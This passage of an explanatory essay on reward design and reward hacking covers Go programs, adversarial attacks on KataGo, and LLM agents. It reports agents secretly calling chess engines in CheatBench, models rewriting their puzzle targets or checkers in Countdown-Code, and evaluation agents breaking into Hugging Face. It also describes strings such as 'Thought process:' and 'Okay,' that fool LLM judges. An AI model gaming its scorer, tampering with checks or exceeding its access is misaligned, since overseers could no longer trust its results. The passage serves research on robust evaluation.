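Halfway through its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the earlier AlphaGo, which had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day. A reward for agreeing with experts, which would have been a plausible choice for a Go program, would have scored the weaker player higher in this comparison.

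A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which was first trained on human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055.

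AlphaZero used the same method with fewer adjustments for Go. Silver and colleagues played it in 100-game matches against leading programs of the time. At Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. At chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, and at shogi it won 90 against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. None of these opponents was used in its training, so the matches tested more than whether it could beat itself. Generating the training games took thousands of Google's specialized processors, so learning can require a lot of computing even when the reward is exact.

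### QZero: learning Go without search

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero at the Chinese company NetEase, using seven graphics cards and no search. A single network estimates the value of every move, and the program mostly chooses moves with high estimates. To update an estimate, it takes the estimated value for the opponent of the position after the move and reverses the sign. Only the last move of a game is learned from a real result, which affects earlier moves through many of the network's own estimates.

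At first this failed. In all three attempts, the network began giving identical outputs and never recovered, although its training error stayed low. The low error meant little, because training largely compared the network's estimates with its other estimates, and these can agree without being right. Liu and Wang then added a starting phase in which every move of a game had the final result, +5 or −5, as its target. With this phase, training got going in all three attempts. The scoring was equally exact in all six attempts, so the difference came from how directly the results reached the network.

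After five months, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform, for which Liu and Wang estimate an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, referring to the original AlphaGo's network playing without search, which is rated about 2,200. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. QZero is therefore a strong amateur, and it is interesting because it reached that level with such a simple method.

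QZero's reward was also not quite the win condition. Liu and Wang wanted it to keep fighting for points in games that were already decided, so they used

r = sign(score) · (5 + 2 · log₁₀(1 + |score|))

where score is the player's margin after komi. A win by half a point earns about 5.35, and a win by 100.5 points about 9.01. Imagine one policy that wins 60% of its games and loses the rest, always by half a point. Its average reward is about 1.07. Another wins only 55%, but by 100.5 points each time, and loses by half a point. It averages about 2.55. The second policy gets more reward while winning less often, so this reward is hackable if the goal is to win. Liu and Wang describe the margin term as optional and report no harm from it. Still, a designer who adds to an exact win condition takes on the problem of choosing the right weights, which the plain result avoids.

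### Points a player can farm

Many video games award points during play, and these seem a convenient reward because they arrive much sooner than the final result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) discusses CoastRunners, the boat-racing game that Skalse and colleagues later cited. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

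The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

CoastRunners satisfies three of the four conditions as well as Go does. Its program gives each run one score, regardless of who is playing, and the boat earned its points entirely through permitted moves. It fails the remaining condition, that the rule define the goal. If the goal had been to get the highest score, circling the lagoon would have been excellent play.

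Google DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a "shaping" reward, an extra reward given along the way to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the reward for each step equals the change in some measure of the situation. If the boat gained a point for every metre it got closer to the finish and lost one for every metre it moved away, a full circle would earn nothing, whereas the targets gave points on every lap.

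Go has tempting intermediate scores too, such as the number of stones captured. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. Strong players often sacrifice stones to gain more elsewhere, and a reward for each capture would have discouraged such sacrifices. AlphaGo Zero received one reward per game, after the last move, so captures increased its reward only when they led to a win.

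## What can still be exploited in a game: the opponent and the program

AlphaGo Zero's reward was exact for every game it played, but it played all its training games against itself. Its training results were therefore a proxy for how it would do against anyone else. An opponent with different habits can reach positions that rarely come up in self-play, and researchers have used unfamiliar positions to beat one of the strongest Go programs. Software also has to apply the rules, and a system that can alter this software may win without playing well. Language models have repeatedly interfered with the software around a game or a puzzle.

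### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for a program that could beat it without being better at Go. They trained a second network, the attacker, on games against a finished KataGo network that was no longer learning. The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. Its search could also query the KataGo network about any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but had no access to the network's parameters.

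In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent picks moves as the searching program would. Wang and colleagues instead had the search take a move from KataGo's own network whenever it reached a position with KataGo to move. A line of play that a careful opponent would refute can therefore score well in the search if KataGo's network gives the wrong reply.

A network with random parameters almost always loses to a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and switched to a stronger opponent whenever the attacker won often enough. The attacker's network also had to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it learned something even from lost games.

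The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. Without search, that network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes as if the game were settled, and the attacker passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, KataGo gets no points for empty areas that also reach the attacker's stones. The 5×5 example with the dead corner stone works the same way on a smaller scale.

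A little search partly protects KataGo. With 8 visits (simulations run before each move), it lost only 15% of games to the same attacker, but it lost 88% when the attacker's search simulated KataGo's search as well as its network.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then closed the loophole with a hand-coded rule that barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

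Researchers trained a new attacker against a patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker builds a group of stones in the middle of the board, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to defend it before the attacker captures the whole ring in a single move.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search, and 95.7% of games when the network used 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched network at 10 million visits. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human experts have since learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

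Amateurs can beat both attackers. A 95.7% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 540 Elo points, so the cyclic attacker would be rated that far above KataGo, which beats professionals, but its losses to amateurs would place it below ordinary club players. No single set of ratings can fit all these results. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern deliberately, because a program that beat KataGo by being stronger overall would not have revealed a specific weakness.

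### KataGo failed, and the rule did not

The pass trick depends on Tromp–Taylor scoring, which counts hopeless stones that people would remove. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues configured it to play by them, so passing early was a real blunder.

The cyclic attack doesn't depend on this peculiarity, because the attacker captures the ring and removes its stones from the board. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists six games against the patched network without search, which the attacker won by 106.5 to 137.5 points. A different method of counting probably couldn't reverse margins this large.

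The judge therefore scored every game correctly. The attackers beat KataGo, as Wang and colleagues wanted, so they were not hacking their reward either.

KataGo's developers wanted a program that plays well against everyone, but its training rewarded results against copies of KataGo. The win condition's four good properties don't prevent this mismatch, because the win condition does not determine which opponents a program meets.

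### Does self-play remove weaknesses?

One would expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because it rewards each side for exploiting the other's mistakes. Game theorists measure what remains by a policy's exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result of policy σ against policy π, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. An equal mixture of rock and paper brings this down to 0.5, and an equal mixture of all three to 0.

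In Go, v also averages 0 if the players take each colour equally often. An attacker that wins 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits has an average result of 0.91, so on this assumption KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.91 out of a possible 1. The true figure could be higher, since a better attacker may exist.

Some idealized forms of self-play provably converge to zero exploitability in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In one form, from 1951, each player chooses the best response to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent starts with rock, the best response is paper. Paper is still best after one rock and one paper, but scissors is best after one rock and three papers. The shares of the three moves gradually approach a third each.

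In rock-paper-scissors, a program that responds only to its latest opponent never settles on a strategy. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors, so after three replacements the program is back where it started. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's test of 55% wins in 400 games.

Real games are less circular than this. AlphaGo Zero improved against outside opponents it had never trained with, so it was not just cycling among strategies. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles in games like Go become rarer as players get stronger. But the results from Wang and colleagues are evidence against relying on this, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo even when KataGo plays at a superhuman level.

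Self-play can also miss a weakness even when strategies don't cycle during training. The same network plays both sides, so if it misjudges large rings of stones, neither side tries to capture one. The mistake therefore loses few games, so training on the results seldom corrects it. An easily found weakness would come up often enough for training to remove it, which may be why the remaining ones look strange to people.

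### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun one of them in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat them.

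One of these found a mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the ban on repeating an earlier board arrangement prevents it. KataGo had trained with this ban, and its network receives a list of the moves it currently forbids.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training a defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against. Later defenders could generally beat all the earlier attackers too, so the defence was improving steadily rather than cycling. But each time, a newly trained attacker found another variation of the ring, often one a human would hardly notice.

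The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which would fail for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it had the same weakness.

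| Defended program | Successful new attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

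The defences did make attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512. However, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, and the last attacker in the series needed 26%.

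Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, generating new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little variety to learn from. Training against many different opponents might therefore work better.

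Later work in other games suggests that this helps only somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods in a two-player game, including League, which trains against such a population. Most of the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one that had learned in single-player mode. But new learners, each trained against one frozen policy, eventually won more than half their games against every policy, and about 94% against those from League.

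Direct matches are also a poor test of robustness. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched agents differed by 28 points when a learner was trained to exploit each one. The size of the gap is uncertain because each agent was tested with only one training run.

### Winning with outside help

Training by reward favours unexpected ways of winning, whether or not people approve of them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Move 37, which the original AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which went against centuries of conventional wisdom. It adds that the same creativity can produce solutions that satisfy the letter of a reward but violate its spirit. A Go program that can only play on one of 361 points or pass can surprise people only on the board, but language models working as agents can also read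 files, run commands and contact other programs.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine such agents favourable positions in chess or Go and asked them to win against another model. A configuration file showed how to contact a game engine, a specialized program that could choose moves for them, and calling it counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called it, while GPT-6 Astra did in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

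An engine's moves are legal, so the judge correctly records the win. But Phan and colleagues wanted to see how the agents would play by themselves. The win condition doesn't require that, and the judge checks only the board, which doesn't show where a move came from.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the agent software and the instructions. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of board games in its maker's own agent software and in 94% in a general-purpose alternative, while Kimi K3's rate fell from 31% in its maker's software to 14% in the alternative. In a separate chess test, originally from Goodhart Labs, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions from asking for a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms to asking for a measure of its chess ability "with other players". The cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from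 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games for each figure.

Phan and colleagues think the original sentence set an obviously impossible task, which left the agents unsure what was expected of them. This seems plausible, but clearer instructions did not reliably stop the cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of chess games with "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt.

An instruction can also leave the outcome of some games undefined. In the noughts and crosses experiment described earlier, *Winning at All Cost* reports that when models were told not to lose, they often quit before making a move that might lead to defeat. People would normally treat quitting as a loss, but the instruction did not mention quitting. The rules of Go avoid this gap only if the software counts an abandoned game as lost.

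Shortcuts like these also occur outside board games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that every model tested exploited its instructions or scoring in most of eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Such tests use models that have already been trained, so they don't show how the behaviour develops when a system can earn reward by changing its own scorer.

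### A puzzle with a scorer the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training task to study this. The model must combine a set of numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is correct. One file holds the puzzle and a space for the answer, another holds the code that checks the answer, and the model can change both.

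The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code reports success after the model's changes, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to measure tampering but did not use it in training. They counted an output as hacked when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

They first trained eight models with no special preparation. Two learned to tamper, while the other six got better at arithmetic. In a second experiment, they took models that had not tampered and first trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini changed the files instead of solving the puzzle.

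After this imitation stage, the models still almost never tampered. Reinforcement learning changed that for two Qwen models within about 100 steps. Their tampering peaked at 80–90% of outputs during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The other models tampered much less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. Khalifa and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between models, but suspect it comes from earlier training.

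The GRPO formula may explain why so few examples can matter. A policy that never tampers is never rewarded for it, so training can't reinforce tampering. But if the policy tampers in one answer out of a hundred and the judge compares answers in groups of eight, about 8% of groups will contain at least one answer that tampers. If that answer is the only one in its group to pass, its advantage is about +2.65, and the update strengthens tampering considerably.

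Tampering also works on every puzzle, including those where honest arithmetic fails. A policy that always tampers earns an average proxy reward of 1, while even a fairly capable policy that honestly solves 70% of puzzles earns 0.7. Some of the models did abandon correct solutions they had previously been able to find.

Models are more likely to tamper with their evaluator when honest rewards are rare. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that could overwrite their evaluator and found three phases. The models first tried to tamper and failed, then tried less often, and later tried again and succeeded. This return to tampering depended strongly on how scarce honest rewards were during the second phase. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, tampered in 99.9% of its outputs and correctly solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

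### Keeping the judge out of reach

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the most susceptible model. Two prompts that forbade changing the tests reduced tampering but damaged honest performance, and the stricter one drove the true reward to zero. Removing the tampered examples before the imitation stage worked better. Tampering then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any remedy.

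Another remedy reduced the reward for a tampered pass from 1 to 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest failure still earned 0, so tampering still earned more than failing. If a policy solves a share q of puzzles honestly, tampering has a higher average reward whenever q is below 1 − p. Honest work has the higher average only when the policy solves more than 75% of puzzles at p = 0.25, or more than 25% at p = 0.75. In the experiment, all three penalties brought tampering below 20%, and larger ones worked better.

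These penalties need a way to detect tampering. In Countdown-Code this is easy, because a program can compare the files before and after the model's turn. Preventing the changes would be simpler still. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checker in a read-only file, separate from the solution file.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to tamper without preparation, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach in every tampered output. It never altered the checking code, so a read-only checker would still have accepted the result. The judge must therefore keep its own copy of the question as well as the rule, and take only the answer from the player. The true reward in Countdown-Code works this way. If the answer is a program, the judge must also run that program where it cannot reach the scoring code.

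AlphaGo Zero was designed with this separation, but an agent with general access to a computer needs explicit barriers, including limits on which files it can read and which other programs it can contact. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which hardening the graders for such agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

Barriers around the immediate task may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organization METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

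A set-up that was safe with one model may also fail with the next. On matched tasks in CheatBench, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and cheated less often even when they found one. Developers who reuse an old training environment therefore have to recheck its barriers with the new model, even if no earlier model got past them.

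## Why learned and human judges give way under training

A learned judge will almost always score some outputs too high, and a system trained by reward tends to find them. Read-only files and separate processes stop the system from rewriting its judge, but they don't help here because these outputs reach the judge in the ordinary way.

A frozen reward model, one whose parameters no longer change, has three of the four properties that protect Go's win condition. It gives each output one score, it treats every policy alike, and a policy that can only submit text has no other way to affect the result. It lacks the fourth property, a score that defines the goal, because its score is a prediction of the verdict that people or another model would have given, and that prediction can be wrong.

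Game results correct the estimates of AlphaGo Zero's network during training. A frozen reward model keeps its errors because training changes only the policy. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy learns to produce more answers of that kind.

### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though the modern wording dates from 1996. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the law in language models and distinguishes several ways it can operate.

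In the simplest, the judge's score is the true score X plus an independent error Z. If both follow a normal distribution, an output that the judge scores at s has an expected true score of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is the average and Var the variance. Suppose X and Z both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An output that the judge scores at 3 then has an expected true score of only 1.5, and the other 1.5 is overestimate. A more accurate judge, with an error variance of 0.25, brings the expected true score up to 2.4. Picking the output with the highest score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for the judge's errors in its favour.

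Errors of this kind make the results disappointing but no worse than before, because in the formula the expected true score still rises whenever the judge's score does. The expected true score can fall only if the judge's errors get worse as the policy changes.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to show how this can happen. Suppose longer answers were always better in the sample used to train the judge. The judge learns to favour length, and a policy trained on its scores writes longer and longer answers. Eventually extra length no longer helps the reader, but the judge keeps raising the score because its training sample contained no answers like these. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

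The judge can also mistake a correlation for a cause. If it rewards length because informative answers tend to be longer, padding an uninformative answer raises its score without improving it. Unlike the previous error, this one raises scores from the first step of training.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Measuring the effect with real people would have required a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

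They measured how far the optimized policy π had moved from the initial policy π_init using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_init(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy generates. If each of these outputs is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the initial one, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3. The drift penalty in language-model training is usually a multiple of the KL, subtracted from the reward.

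Gao and colleagues tested two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n selection, the language model stays the same, but it writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL is then log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

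where the initial policy has a score of 0. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the judge's failures on unfamiliar outputs pull it down. Both depend on the proxy.

The table works through the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic.

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
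| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which in this example means choosing from 148 responses. Choosing from 60,000 gives a true score hardly higher than choosing from 4. The proxy score keeps rising because the best of a larger set scores at least as high on average, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

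Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and falls back to zero at 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so the same KL can mean different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

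Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. Results for individual questions were much less orderly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was far higher than the sponge's. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold judge is also a learned judge, and many people would disagree with its ranking here.

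Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not reach its peak true score noticeably sooner. The drift penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

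### What later work has changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The problem therefore persists without a separate judge, presumably because the policy still learns from a limited set of preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

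Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, where the true scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, they prove that

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the allowed KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

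The amount of data limits the policy because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others. The policy can at most pick the best response they cover, and the best of N normal draws improves only with the square root of log N. If p is 1, the limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

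Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the peak true score closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but growth in proportion to M fitted much worse, at 0.571. So the exact form is less certain than the conclusion that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns.

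They advise letting the permitted KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that the limit depends on how much the judge has learned instead of being fixed. But the experiments used a simulated judge and selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Real judges can also generalize to responses outside their comparisons, which the theory accounts for only crudely.

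Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the judge on them. Using their formula, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the training among k successive judges adds βd · log k to the true score. In the reinforcement-learning example, training against one judge gives a true score of zero at a distance of 7.4, while training against four successive judges would give about 5.1. These gains are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Retraining also does not reduce the independent errors in each new judge.

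### Human graders

In these experiments the gold judge is right by definition. When people provide the labels, there is a second gap, between what they approve and what they want. A reward model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will also predict their mistakes, and new labels from the same people won't correct those mistakes.

Gao and colleagues cite an early example from Christiano and co-authors (2017), in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. From some angles, a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand holding it, so the graders rewarded the appearance. A second camera would have helped them see the difference.

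For text, there may be no equivalent of a second camera to show what the first view missed. A grader who can't tell whether a long argument is sound has to rely on signs such as fluency and confidence, and a policy can learn to produce those signs. In 2024 Wen and co-authors found that training a language model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. This is worse than not improving the model, because the people checking it become less likely to catch its mistakes.

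Both findings predate the current generation of models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more recent evidence from a widely used product, though OpenAI changed too many things at once to show how much of the model's flattery came from users' ratings. The trials with users had looked good, which shows that a developer cannot safely rely on users' approval to check a judge that is itself based on approval.

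### Language models as graders

A language model costs much less than a human grader and can compare an answer with a reference in any format, but a policy can still learn to exploit it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded these openings even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. A response consisting of a single colon could also earn a reward from some judges.

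Gupta and Joshi report that, in this work, such near-empty responses had average false positive rates of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1. Even 6% is high for a response that contains no answer. These judges are now old, but the larger judges tested were not reliably safer than the smaller ones. In the collapsed run, 94.26% of outputs had become "Thought Process:".

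In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested judges that reply only yes or no. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, replacing wrong answers with the single word "Okay," turned a no into a yes for 50% to 87% of them, depending on the set of problems. They also searched for other short strings and found collections that could fool most of the general-purpose judges they tested more than 90% of the time. That figure is a worst case, because the string replaces the whole answer and only one string in the collection has to work. When they instead added the strings to the end of a real but wrong solution, the rates were at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and up to 58% for one based on Llama.

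To test whether a policy would find such weaknesses on its own, Li and colleagues trained a small one, with 0.5 billion parameters, without showing it any of the strings. They ran the training ten times on each of two sets of maths problems, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The policy collapsed, which they define as at least 200 false positives in a run, in five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K. Across both sets, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

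An empty output is easy to produce and can be submitted for any problem. The policy solved fewer than one in five MATH problems, so submitting nothing earned more on average once the judge accepted empty outputs more often than the policy solved problems. A better policy has less to gain from this. In three 7-billion-parameter runs on MATH, the policy collected between 96 and 191 false positives, which was below the threshold for collapse but still harmful.

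Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings they had found. On MATH, average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the twenty runs with the hardened judge collapsed. Approvals of empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. Two of the ten MATH runs still ended with very short outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that a new search found strings that fooled the hardened judges up to 31% of the time.

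The strings that worked on other models fooled another judge, general-verifier, less than 4% of the time. But when Li and colleagues used it for training, all five runs collapsed. The policy learned to submit unfinished solutions with no answer, and the judge generated an answer while grading and then approved it. Testing a judge against known tricks therefore gives little assurance that it will resist tricks the policy discovers during training.

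Judges can also become less accurate as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge supplying the gold scores. If the gold judge is fooled too, a developer may not notice the decline.

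### DeepSeek's choice of rules

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because it found them open to exploitation. The results above support that choice for problems with exact answers, since a program can reject any response in which it finds no answer.

Gupta and Joshi also consider the choice sound, but they add that replacing a rule with a learned judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. Random errors are much less harmful because a policy cannot learn to cause them. DeepSeek still needed some learned judges, because it could not write a rule to measure the helpfulness it wanted from the finished DeepSeek-R1.

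### Why learned judges remain useful

For many goals, the alternative to a learned judge is a rule that measures something other than the goal. A program can count the words in a summary or check that it mentions certain names, but a good summary includes what matters, which depends on the text and the reader. A learned judge is an imperfect proxy for such a goal, but any simple rule is too, and it may be a worse one.

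Rules can also reject many correct answers where they do apply. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, and only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. The policy gets no reward for a correct answer that the checker rejects, so a valid but unusual way of writing an answer may never be reinforced. A model acting as judge can recognize many of these answers. In one comparison, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved the policy they trained, but those that were right at most 81% of the time made it worse.

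Some learned judges are more robust than others. A generative verifier writes its verdict as text, while a discriminative verifier outputs a score directly. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, but discriminative verifiers resisted them. During training, the policy also exploited a fine-tuned generative verifier but not a discriminative one.

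This may not hold for every judge that outputs a score. The proxies of Gao and colleagues output scores and still led to a decline. Li and colleagues also took strings discovered with a yes-or-no judge and tested them on a scoring model with 70 billion parameters. With the strings, an average of 80.9% of bad responses received one of the top two scores out of five, compared with 37.7% without them. A judge with a low false positive rate can also reject many correct responses. One maths reward model wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

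### A critic that chooses what to check

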